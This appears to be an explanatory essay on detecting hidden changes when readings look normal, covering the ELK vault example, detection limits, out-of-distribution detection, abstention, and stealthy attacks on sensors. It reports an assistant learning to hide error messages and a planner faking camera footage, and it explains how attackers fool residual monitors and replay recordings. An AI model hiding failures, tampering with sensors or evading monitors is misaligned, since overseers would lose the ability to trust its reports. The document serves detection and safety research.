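# Detecting hidden changes in the world when observations look normal

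## How a dangerous change can leave every reading normal

An AI system and the people who supervise it rely on readings such as camera images, log files, test results and the weight on a pressure plate. These readings cover only part of what matters, so a situation can become dangerous without any of them showing it. Someone may have tampered with a camera, an intruder may be standing out of view, or a program may have discarded its own error messages. Research on detecting hidden changes studies what anyone can still notice when that happens. It draws on AI safety, machine learning and control engineering, where researchers worry about an attacker who damages a power grid or a water network while the instruments keep giving normal readings.

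Researchers pursue four broad approaches. They can have a system decline to act, or pass the case to a person, when its inputs look unfamiliar (abstention). They can add sensors, compare them with one another and probe them. The other two approaches involve looking inside the AI model, either to try to get it to report what it has inferred about the world or to flag outputs it produced for unusual reasons. Which approaches can work depends on what trace the hidden change leaves, and where.

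### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. A diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and actuators. Nobody knows how to operate the actuators well by hand, so an AI system does it. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure goes through many action sequences to find one whose predicted footage looks good.

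Suppose a robber is coming to steal the diamond. One plan traps the robber, so the camera keeps showing the real diamond. Another lets the robber take it, but leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal or feeds the camera a false picture. The predicted footage is the same, so both plans get the same rating, and the search doesn't favour the one that protects the diamond. People could reject the bad plan by reading it if it were short, but plans that defeat a sophisticated robber may be far too complicated for anyone to follow.

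A tiny physical difference can be enough to hide a theft from a camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the undisturbed room. If the screen takes a second to go up, the footage reveals the robber. The robber then halves that time with each new attempt. The camera still records the movement on the ninth attempt. On the tenth, which is physically almost the same, the whole movement fits between two frames, and the video is indistinguishable from one of a quiet night.

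The same can happen in ordinary software. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an assistant that installs programs by running commands and can send error messages to a file that discards them. A user who sees a clean log cannot tell whether the assistant left the machine alone or failed and hid the message. If the user interprets clean logs optimistically, training on the user's ratings rewards hiding errors. The paper proves a general result for cases where each state of the world produces one fixed observation. If training on human ratings arrives at a policy that falls short of the true optimum, that policy makes its performance look better than it is, sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or does both. Search and training therefore push behaviour into blind spots, where accidents can also go unnoticed.

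### What no detector can do

In Lang and colleagues' notation, s is the state of the world, o is the observation, and P(o | s) is the probability that state s produces observation o. The hidden state is whatever part of s matters but does not show directly in o. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) use the term "imperceptible novelty" for cases where the world is new but the observation is not, and they note that an agent cannot react to such novelty directly.

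A detector, for present purposes, is any rule that receives o and raises an alarm with some probability φ(o) between 0 and 1. Its false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing is wrong. Its detection rate is the probability of an alarm when there has been tampering. Let P₀ be the distribution of observations without tampering and P₁ the distribution with it. Then

detection rate − false alarm rate = Σ φ(o) · [P₁(o) − P₀(o)],

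summing over all possible observations. To make this as large as possible, the detector should alarm on every observation that is more probable under tampering, and on no other. The sum then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions,

TV(P₁, P₀) = ½ Σ |P₁(o) − P₀(o)|,

and no choice of φ gets beyond it. So the detection rate is at most the false alarm rate plus TV. If the two distributions are identical, TV is zero and the two rates are equal.

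Suppose a camera's picture flickers in 10% of normal hours and 20% of hours with tampering. The total variation distance (TV) between the two cases is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A detector that raises an alarm whenever the picture flickers catches 20% of the tampering, with a 10% false alarm rate. No detector that gets one hour of this record can achieve a larger difference between those two rates. If the tampering improves until flicker is back at 10%, TV falls to 0. A detector that catches half of the tampering must then also raise an alarm in half of all normal hours, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

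Most detectors output a score, and the user chooses the threshold. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. The flicker score reaches 0.55, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The same limit has been widely discussed in work on telling machine-written text from human writing. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) bases its whole analysis on the inequality above. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the best possible AUROC as ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.595 for TV = 0.1, and *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) constructs a pair of distributions and a detector that reach that maximum exactly. The flicker example falls short of it because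 flicker also happens on good days, and reaching the maximum requires some readings that occur only with tampering.

If the readings have the same distribution before and after a change, no way of processing them can detect it, however many are collected. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank shares, applies the data-processing inequality to show this. A fixed computation on the data can never increase the total variation distance between two distributions, so when the distributions coincide, every statistic computed from the data, such as a mean, quantile or variance, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at every sample size.

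More data helps only if the change makes some difference to the readings. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that the total variation distance (TV) then grows with the number of independent samples. In the camera example, suppose an operator watches for a hundred hours and raises an alarm if the camera flickers in fifteen or more of them. If the hours are independent, this catches about 92% of tampering, with a false alarm rate of about 7%. But if the camera flickers in 10% of hours whether or not someone has tampered with it, watching for a hundred hours helps no more than watching for one.

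### Three cases

All of this depends on what the detector receives. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) states the same bound for monitors that watch AI-written programs, and notes that it covers everything supplied to the monitor, including reference records. A theft can be invisible in one frame, visible in an hour of video, and obvious to someone who has also read the plan.

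In case (i), the change leaves no trace in anything recorded. Boult and colleagues illustrate this with CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. Their example adds a second cart that the program never observes and that never touches the first. Changes to the second cart are real but don't affect the data.

That example was designed to be harmless, but control engineers have built harmful ones. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) study linear models of physical plants in which an attacker knows the full system and can alter any part of the process or any measurement. They show that an attack is undetectable exactly when some normal operating condition would have produced the same output. They also give conditions under which such attacks exist, and design one that steals water from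 a reservoir in a model of a municipal network and another that destabilises a small power system. In both examples, the outputs remain consistent with normal operation. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) also gives conditions under which stealthy attacks exist, and these conditions do not depend on the choice of detector. In case (i), detecting the change therefore requires a new reading, because a better algorithm cannot help.

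In **case (ii)**, each reading is ordinary by itself, and the change shows only in relations between readings or over time. In CartPole, the program observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not the strength of its own push. If someone changes that strength, all four numbers can stay within their usual ranges, but the next state no longer matches what the old physics predicts. Boult and colleagues use this prediction gap to measure how novel the new world is. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) uses the same idea in a detector that compares what a learned model of the environment predicts after an action with what the agent then observes.

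Pasqualetti and colleagues show precisely what a monitor gains by watching over time. A static monitor checks the measurements at each instant separately. It can never detect an attack that acts on the physical process and leaves the sensors alone, because the sensors accurately report whatever state the process is in. A dynamic monitor also uses the equations of motion, so an attacker can evade it only with a signal that fits those equations at every moment. This is much harder, but still possible in some systems.

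A change can leave a trace in the observations that no check uses. Cao and colleagues had AI agents write programs for several tasks, along with runtime checks that should raise an alarm when a program's assumptions fail. One program plays Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers, and it checks that reaching a diver adds one to the number aboard. The experimenters then changed the game so that divers swim away. The submarine never reaches a diver, so the check never applies, and no alarm is raised even though rescues drop to zero.

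Across the Seaquest programs, the checks missed 52% of failures. Adding recorded relations that the experimenters had selected as informative about the change cut the misses to 4%, while adding the same number of unrelated relations left them at 50%. Selecting the informative relations required knowing the change, so this result shows that the records contained the evidence, but it is a weaker guide to how easily an agent would find it. Adding 32 relations drawn at random, which required no knowledge of the change, also cut the misses to 4%.

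Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the general statistical tool for flagging inputs that differ from a model's training data. Some methods flag inputs the model is uncertain about. Others measure how far an input is from the training data, usually using features the model computes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects to both because a model can be uncertain about a familiar input, and a large distance in feature space is not the same as coming from a different distribution.

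A common choice of distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point x lies from the training mean μ in units that account for how the features vary together:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where C is the covariance matrix of the training data. Let the two features be the diamond's brightness according to two cameras, each scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both cameras read one standard deviation too bright, the point is (1, 1) and D is about 1.03. If one reads a standard deviation too bright and the other a standard deviation too dark, the point is (1, −1) and D is √20, about 4.47. Neither camera's reading is remarkable alone. But if the training data follow a bell curve in two dimensions, over half of them lie farther out than (1, 1), and only about one point in 22,000 lies farther out than (1, −1). Someone who tampers with one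 camera risks the large value. Someone who feeds both cameras the same false picture gets back to the small one.

In **case (iii)**, the full input contains a trace that only a capable model can read. Besides the final footage, the vault's predictor receives the earlier footage and the proposed actions, which can differ between a plan that guards the diamond and a plan that fakes it. The Alignment Forum post *some hacky elk ideas* points out that readings after the tampering can be identical to normal ones even though earlier readings led the predictor to expect tampering, and that people do not know which signs to look for. TV may be zero on the final footage but close to 1 on the whole input. The detection limit then allows a nearly perfect detector, but the inference it must make is difficult.

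That difficulty can be arbitrarily large. Christiano and colleagues mention a person who writes a text and encrypts it. An equally intelligent observer would need exponential time to recover the text. In an example closer to the vault, they imagine an attack that uses a fact about transistors, unknown to people, to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look innocent. A person who reads the plan for this attack has all the evidence and sees nothing wrong.

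Christiano and colleagues argue that a model which correctly forecasts the footage after a complicated plan must in some sense represent the fact that the camera has stopped showing the room. In their test case the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of linked probabilities for the parts of a situation. If it forecasts a diamond on camera *because* of tampering, the tampering has to appear somewhere in the network. I find no gap in that inference, but a predictor can forecast the diamond without basing the forecast on the tampering.

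A crude predictor that always forecasts a picture of the diamond in place is right whether a plan guards the diamond or fakes the picture, and wrong only when a plan does neither. Accurate prediction therefore requires a model to track what a plan actually does only if the training data include failed defences and botched fakes.

When the predictor does keep track, the result is somewhere in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The simplest way to read them is with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations to answer one question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues describe an easy case, in which a single neuron tracks the answer, so looking at that neuron is enough. They expect the hard cases to be those where a familiar human concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals.

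A probe also needs examples with known answers, and people can provide these only for situations they understand. Much of the work therefore starts from a trusted set of examples in which people are confident that no tampering or other misbehaviour occurred. For the vault, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* assumes a trusted set in which the diamond always appears safe because it is safe.

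### What each answer has to work with

Watching the inputs and abstaining relies on current inputs differing from the training data. In case (i) they do not differ. In case (ii) the method can work if the detector examines readings together and over time. In case (iii) the input contains the evidence, but the detector has to respond to that particular evidence, and a plan that fakes the footage may be statistically similar to any other long, complicated plan.

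Adding and probing sensors is the only one of the four answers that changes o, so it is the only one that can help in case (i). With a pressure plate under the diamond, a theft that would have left no trace can make the plate and the camera disagree, which is case (ii).

The data-processing inequality also limits what can be learned by getting the predictor to report the information in its internal state. The predictor computes that state from its inputs, so the state cannot contain information about the vault beyond what the inputs and the predictor's training support. It can, however, contain the result of an inference that no person or simple detector could carry out. The method is therefore aimed at case (iii). In case (i), the predictor cannot detect the hidden fact any better than anyone else can.

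Mechanistic anomaly detection uses the same internals to flag outputs that the model produced for unusual reasons. The Alignment Research Center distinguishes this from ordinary anomaly detection, noting that a model may process an innocuous input abnormally and a strange input normally. When the robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage stays continuous, but no longer because light is reflecting off one stable object. A predictor that models the swap has to compute the same picture in a different way.

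## Watching the inputs and abstaining when they are unfamiliar

The simplest defence is to notice when an input does not resemble the training data, and then to stop or call a person. Many detectors can be added to a finished model without retraining it, and they need no theory of how the model works and no examples of the danger. Many dangerous situations also look different from the training data. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) trained models on eight handwritten letters in lower case and tested them on a mixture of lower case and capitals. SelectiveNet, an existing method that learns when to abstain, was wrong on only 0.8% of the letters it accepted from the mixture, but it also refused 21% of ordinary lower-case letters.

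Researchers distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar input. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines them in terms of an input x and its correct label y. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not, as when a doctor has drawn on the skin next to a mole. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, so p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays roughly the same. Taken literally, that second formula describes a hidden change quite well, since the images look the same as before but their correct labels have changed. The benchmarks are easier because the change is visible in the input. In the paper's semantic tests, for example, the new class consists of metal nuts and pills with visible ink on them.

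Detection scores vary a lot even when the evidence is visible in the inputs. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, estimated how probable an image's features are under the training data and flagged images with improbable features. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. A detector fitted to CIFAR-10 distinguished its images from those in CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89, but the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.73 when the detector was fitted to CIFAR-100 instead.

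Anthony and colleagues tested 40 methods on seven benchmarks and found that the colour of a foreign object can determine whether a detector responds to it. Their skin classifier had learned to focus on reddish lesions. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, although black ink looks less like skin. Most of the other methods also did worse on colours unlike the lesion's.

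The distance formula may explain why. It divides each deviation by the standard deviation of the training features in that direction, so a shift of 3 units adds 1 to the squared distance if the standard deviation is 3, and 36 if it is 0.5. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in ink colour lie mostly along directions where the training features vary widely, so they add little to the distance. Removing those directions reduced the problem for several methods, but finding them required examples of the foreign objects in different colours.

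### Novelty and error

A model can classify an unfamiliar input correctly and misclassify a familiar one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, because novelty is only a proxy for error. When they moderately brightened test photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell by about 13%, but the classifier still labelled more than 80% of them correctly. A perfect novelty detector that counted the brightened photographs as novel would reject all those correct answers. It would also accept every mistake on a familiar-looking photograph, which is the more dangerous failure.

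In a comparison of six monitors across 54 combinations of model and unfamiliar data, covering new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks, the monitor that was best at detecting novelty was not reliably the one that caught the most errors, and very good novelty detection could give a false impression of safety. Monitors also improved when developers fitted them only on training examples that the model got right.

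I think the argument is right for labelled photographs, where anyone can count the errors. It is harder to act on in the vault, because the missing labels are the ones for nights when someone tampered with the camera. The definition of a safe input is also hard to apply there. Guérin and colleagues call an input x safe if f(x) = Ω(x), where f is the model and Ω(x) is the true answer. If the same picture of a quiet vault can occur with the diamond present or gone, then "is the diamond there?" has no single true answer for that picture, and the monitor must accept or refuse both cases together.

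### What normal data alone can teach

A detector usually learns from normal data only, because nobody has a representative sample of everything that could go wrong. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this can work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper. They consider families of paired normal and abnormal distributions, and call detection learnable for a family if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available detector on every pair as its training data grow. They prove that detection is not learnable for the family of all such pairs, because normal and abnormal inputs may overlap.

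Suppose a camera flickers on 10% of normal nights. In one possible world every theft comes with flicker, and in another no theft does. The training data are the same in both worlds, so the algorithm has to produce the same rule. If half of the test nights are thefts, a rule that raises an alarm on flicker errs on 5% of nights in the first world and 55% in the second. A rule that raises an alarm only when there is no flicker errs on 95% of nights in the first world and 45% in the second, which is the lowest possible error rate in that world. More recordings of normal nights do not help to choose between the rules.

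Even when normal and abnormal inputs do not overlap, detection may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues show that, in this case, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow any type of detector and still find the task impossible to learn in general. Any finite sample of normal inputs is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between normal and abnormal, and the abnormal region can begin arbitrarily close to the sampled points.

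Their positive results require more assumptions about the data. If every abnormal input is farther than some known distance τ from every normal one, a detector can accept inputs within τ of a training example and refuse the rest. It will never accept an abnormal input, and its false alarms disappear as the training set grows. If the normal region also has a known maximum size, there is a limit on how many examples this takes. The minimum distance is not needed if either distribution is smooth and the two do not overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work as well as they do because real data and benchmarks have properties like these. Fang and colleagues similarly find that detection is learnable when abnormal images clearly differ from the training set in both content and style, but conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

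Järve and colleagues identify a different assumption, that abnormal inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. The best possible score for an input is the ratio of its probability among abnormal inputs to its probability among normal ones. If abnormal inputs are spread evenly, the numerator is constant, so it is optimal to flag the inputs with the lowest probability among normal ones. An even spread may be a reasonable guess about accidents that nobody can foresee, but it is a bad guess about sensor tampering, which makes abnormal inputs most common where normal ones are most common.

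### A model that makes strange actions look ordinary

Many detectors measure distance in features that a model has computed, so the model can erase a difference before the detector measures it. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in robots that plan with a learned dynamics model. This network predicts the next situation, in compressed form, from the current situation and an action. The detector checks whether the prediction resembles transitions from the training data.

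Their simplest test is a simulated vehicle that steers around an obstacle at constant speed. The training data contain no collisions, so they cover only a narrow range of safe steering commands near the obstacle. The model therefore had little data on the effects of other commands there, and its predictions barely changed with the steering. When a command would have driven the vehicle into the obstacle, the model predicted a transition similar to the familiar safe ones, and the alarm did not go off.

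Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of detector. One measured the distance to the nearest training examples, and its average score stayed below the alarm threshold no matter how far the steering moved from the data. An ensemble, which measures disagreement between separately trained models, sometimes gave a lower score as the command became stranger, because all the models shared a bias. A density method called flow matching responded best, but still accepted some unsafe commands. The researchers set the thresholds on normal data. This limits false alarms on similar data but doesn't show how many dangerous commands get through.

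They also prove when this failure must occur. Let d be the distance between a new command and a familiar one. Suppose the true next state moves by at least m·d, while the model's prediction moves by at most L·d, with L smaller than m. If the prediction for the familiar command is off by ε₀, the error for the new command is at least (m − L)·d − ε₀, since the old error can offset part of the new one. The alarm score rises by at most K·L·d, where K is the score's sensitivity to changes in the prediction. If the familiar command's score is γ below the alarm threshold, the detector accepts every command with

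(E + ε₀)/(m − L) < d ≤ γ/(K·L),

even though the prediction error exceeds E. (The command must also be close enough to the familiar one for the assumed rates to hold.) With m = 1, L = 0.1, K = 1, ε₀ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, every command between 0.5 and 1 unit away passes with an error above 0.4. The less the model responds to commands, the wider this range becomes.

Their remedy adds a training penalty when the predictions respond too weakly to the action, but only in situations that the data cover well. They then used each detector to block suspicious commands from a controller that steered at random. The table gives the share of runs that stayed safe, out of 200 in simulation and 50 on a real robot.

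| Detector | Simulation, standard model | Simulation, with penalty | Real robot, standard model | Real robot, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Flow matching | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Ensemble | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

The penalty helps throughout, although the choice of detector often matters more. On the real robot, the difference between 90% and 100% is only five runs. Yu and colleagues aim only to make unfamiliar actions detectable, and the penalty does not make the predictions correct.

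The predictor in the vault could fail in the same way. If it forecasts a picture of the diamond for almost any plan, a monitor that checks the forecast won't flag a plan unlike any before it. Making the predictor more responsive helps if the plan changes what the camera will show. But m measures the change in the next *observation*, so it is zero for a plan that changes only the hidden state, and even a perfect predictor forecasts the familiar picture.

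### What abstention can guarantee

An abstaining classifier applies a rule h to inputs in a set S and abstains on all others. Abstaining on every input would prevent all errors, so a useful guarantee has to limit both errors and abstentions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove such a guarantee, which holds however much the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

Let P be the distribution of training inputs, Q the distribution of test inputs, and f the function that gives the right answer. The function f must belong to a known class C of rules with a finite VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible the class is. Their algorithm, Rejectron, receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled examples from Q. It works as follows:

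1. Choose a rule h from C that fits the training labels.
2. Search C for another rule c that agrees with h on every training input, but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only inputs that the classifier still accepts.
3. Abstain wherever c and h disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such rule is left.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier then gives a wrong answer on at most 2ε of future inputs from Q and abstains on at most ε of those from P, where

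ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For d = 10, δ = 0.01 and a million examples of each kind, ε is about 3.4%.

The limit on errors comes from one short step. When the algorithm stops, no rule in C fits the training data and still disagrees with h on more than ε of the test inputs. But the true function f is in C and fits the training data, so the algorithm could have chosen it as c. It follows that h and f disagree on at most ε of the test inputs among those accepted. (The factor of 2 covers future inputs from Q.)

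This step requires the right answer to be a function of the input, and the same function in training and testing. Goldwasser and colleagues state this assumption and note that it would fail for a detector of illegal images if the law changed. It also fails when the answer depends on hidden state. The right answer is then g(x, z), where x is the input and z is 0 if the camera is working and 1 if someone is feeding it a false picture. If z was always 0 in training, the algorithm learns f(x) = g(x, 0). After the tampering, it still keeps h close to f, but f now gives the wrong answer.

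This failure is certain if a thief replays footage from the training set. Rejectron never abstains on those inputs, because every c agrees with h on all of them, so the output is "safe" every time.

A hidden fact may matter in only a few cases. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a setting where no rule is perfect, but some rule in C errs on at most a fraction η of cases in both training and testing. They show that no algorithm can then guarantee that its test error rate and its rate of refusing normal inputs are both below √(η/8). If hidden facts make the best rule wrong in 2% of cases, this limit is 5%.

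*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that the earlier work proved the unlabelled test examples necessary. In a second test with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues imitated a spammer who finds one misclassified example of each letter and submits thousands of almost identical copies. SelectiveNet, which decides on each input without using the test set, had an error rate of 77%. An algorithm that uses the test set can detect the unusually large number of copies even if each one looks normal. A simplified version of their method, which learns to tell training inputs from test inputs, kept errors low while refusing few normal letters.

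The detection limit still applies to abstention, because the refusal rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Unlike a system that only classifies inputs, an agent can cause the danger itself through its actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that considers many models of the world and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It can also hand the decision to a mentor, such as a person, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might earn much more reward.

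They prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Designers do not have to describe the event or even be able to recognise it.

To see why, take the true model of the world, μ, and an unprecedented event E. Now imagine another model, μ_E, that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. As long as E has not happened, both models predict the same data, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the models that the agent considers. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that this protection holds for the agent's whole life is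 at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the probability that the agent gave this model at the start. If that was one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999.

Cohen and Hutter define an event as a set of histories, each paired with the agent's next action. A history contains past actions, observations and rewards, but not hidden states. So "the diamond is gone" is not an event in this sense if the same history and next action can occur whether or not the diamond is gone.

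The theorem can still cover some hidden harm, because the agent's own action is part of the record. Suppose the agent is about to carry out a plan that lets a robber take the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture. Designers can define E as the set of histories and actions that lead to such a theft. The plan then belongs to E even if the later footage looks normal. This is an advantage over a monitor that only checks whether observations look familiar.

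This approach does not help when somebody else makes the hidden change. For example, an intruder might move the diamond under a robot arm, out of the camera's view, so that the arm's usual movement will crush it. The record, including the arm's next movement, is the same as it would be on a harmless night. Any event that contains the dangerous movement therefore also contains the harmless one, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid the dangerous movement must also give up the harmless one or ask the mentor.

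Cohen and Hutter also discuss sensor tampering by the agent. An agent whose reward depends on a camera or on numbers typed at a keyboard may consider a model in which those readings are the reward, which would make taking over the device the best plan. It may also consider a model in which the reward depends on whether its operators are satisfied. Both models predict the same reward for ordinary behaviour. An ordinary Bayesian agent might try the takeover to find out which model is right, but a pessimistic agent that considers both would expect little reward from it, because the operators would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter's argument is informal and depends on the second model being probable enough for the agent to consider.

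The agent also cannot be built as described. The theorem assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true one, and the calculations are intractable unless that set is very simple. Approximations might keep some of the protection, but the proof does not cover them.

### When a hidden cause becomes more common

A hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the right answers is known as an unobserved confounder. Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, study what happens when the distribution of such a variable Z changes between training and use. For an input X and an answer Y,

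P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z | X),

summing over the possible values of Z. The right prediction for a given input is an average over hidden cases, so it changes when those cases become more or less common.

Suppose that when the camera shows a quiet night, the diamond is present 99% of the time if no skilled thieves are active and 40% of the time if some are. If skilled thieves are active on 1% of nights, the correct probability that the diamond is present, given a quiet picture, is 98.4%. If they become active on half of all nights, it falls to 69.5%. If the thieves don't affect how often each picture appears, the distribution of pictures stays the same, so a monitor that watches the inputs does not detect the change, even though the model's answer becomes badly overconfident.

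Prashant and colleagues show that a model can sometimes correct for such a shift if its training data include either a proxy, which is a noisy measurement of Z, or several sources with different mixtures of hidden cases. In one of their examples, Z is a family's socioeconomic status, and the proxies are the father's occupation and the family's income. The method learns to estimate Z from the input and trains a separate predictor for each value of Z. At test time, it estimates the new mixture from unlabelled inputs and reweights the predictors, without needing the proxy.

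This requires the inputs to contain information about Z. For each hidden case, at least one input must make that case more than 50% probable. The vault example fails this condition because no picture contains information about the thieves. Every hidden case must also have occurred in training, so the approach does not cover new methods of tampering. Finally, someone must already have a proxy or a second source of data. For the thieves, that means finding a measurement that responds to their activity when the camera does not.

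## Adding sensors, comparing them and probing the system

If a camera cannot distinguish a guarded diamond from a good fake, one remedy is to add a sensor that can. A scale under the pedestal would detect a fake of the wrong weight, and a second camera might record the robber at the door. This approach treats the hidden change as a gap in what the instruments measure. It involves adding sensors, comparing their readings, and disturbing the system to see whether it responds as it should. Much of the theory comes from control engineering.

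### Checking redundant readings

Grid operators cannot observe the full state of a power grid directly, so they estimate it. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) describes the usual method. The operator collects the readings in a vector z and assumes that

z = Hx + e,

where x is the state of the grid, e is measurement error, and H is a known matrix that turns a state into the readings it should produce. The operator finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and computes the residual r = z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate leaves unexplained. If the length of r exceeds a threshold τ, at least one reading is probably bad. The test needs redundancy. With only one independent reading per unknown, some x̂ fits any set of readings exactly, and the residual is always zero.

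Suppose two equally reliable thermometers measure the temperature in the vault. H is then a column of two ones, and x̂ is the average of the two readings. If a fault adds 5 degrees to one reading, an error of (5, 0), the average rises by 2.5 and the residuals are +2.5 and −2.5. If something adds 5 degrees to both readings, an error of (5, 5), the average rises by 5, twice as much, but the residuals stay at zero, so the test raises no alarm.

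The same thing happens with any error of the form Hc, where c is a vector. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) gives the short proof. Adding Hc to the readings moves the best estimate from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is the old one. The false readings are exactly those that would appear if the state had really changed by c. Research on such attacks against power grids goes back to Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*.

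An attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the grid to avoid detection. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, study the nonlinear equations for alternating current. The combinations of readings that the physics allows form a curved surface, and residual tests may fail on any false readings that lie on it. This limit comes from the shape of the surface and does not depend on what the attacker knows, so a fault that happened to produce such readings could presumably go undetected too.

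More sensors help, and Pasqualetti and colleagues give a way to measure how much. To make the readings show a false state, an attacker has to alter every reading that would differ between the false state and the true one. If only the camera responds to the diamond, falsifying its reading is enough. If a scale and a laser beam also respond to the diamond, the attacker has to falsify all three readings consistently. Extra sensors that do not respond to the diamond don't make this any harder.

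Identifying which sensor is wrong takes more redundancy than detecting that one is. With two thermometers, an error of +5 in one leaves the same residuals as an error of −5 in the other. With three, an error of (5, 0, 0) leaves residuals of about (3.3, −1.7, −1.7), and the largest in magnitude belongs to the faulty thermometer. But an error of (5, 5, 0) leaves (1.7, 1.7, −3.3), where the largest in magnitude belongs to the only thermometer that still works. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that some attack on k components is impossible to trace to those components if and only if some attack on at most 2k components is impossible to detect.

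### Disturbances that fit the physics

In slightly simplified form, Pasqualetti and colleagues describe a system that changes over time by

ẋ = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx + Du,

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, y the readings and u the disturbance. The term Bu acts on the physical process and Du acts on the sensors. Let y(x₀, u, t) be the readings at time t if the system starts in state x₀. A disturbance u is undetectable if an undisturbed run could have given the same readings, which here means that there are starting states x₁ and x₂ such that

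y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

Because the equations are linear, subtracting the undisturbed run from the disturbed one leaves a motion of the state caused by the disturbance. This motion produces readings of zero throughout. Engineers call it the zero dynamics of the system.

Suppose a thief draws 10 litres an hour from a water tank with one gauge. A test that checks each reading separately finds nothing odd, because any level between empty and full is possible. A monitor that compares the readings with the normal inflow and outflow detects the unexplained fall. The thief can defeat this monitor too, by adding 10t litres to the gauge's reading after t hours. This cancels the loss, so after a day 240 litres are gone but the readings are the same as an untouched tank's. With a meter on the pipe, the thief would also have to falsify the meter's readings to match the gauge's.

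Pasqualetti and colleagues show that an attack undetectable in a noise-free system remains undetectable when the system is noisy, and noise also lets an attacker hide disturbances that look like normal fluctuations.

### Secret signals

The thief at the tank understands the physics and corrects the gauge continuously. An easier attack is to record the sensors on a quiet day and play the recording back. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to intruders replaying a security video while they work. The attack suits someone who knows nothing about the system's dynamics except that the system should be in a steady state.

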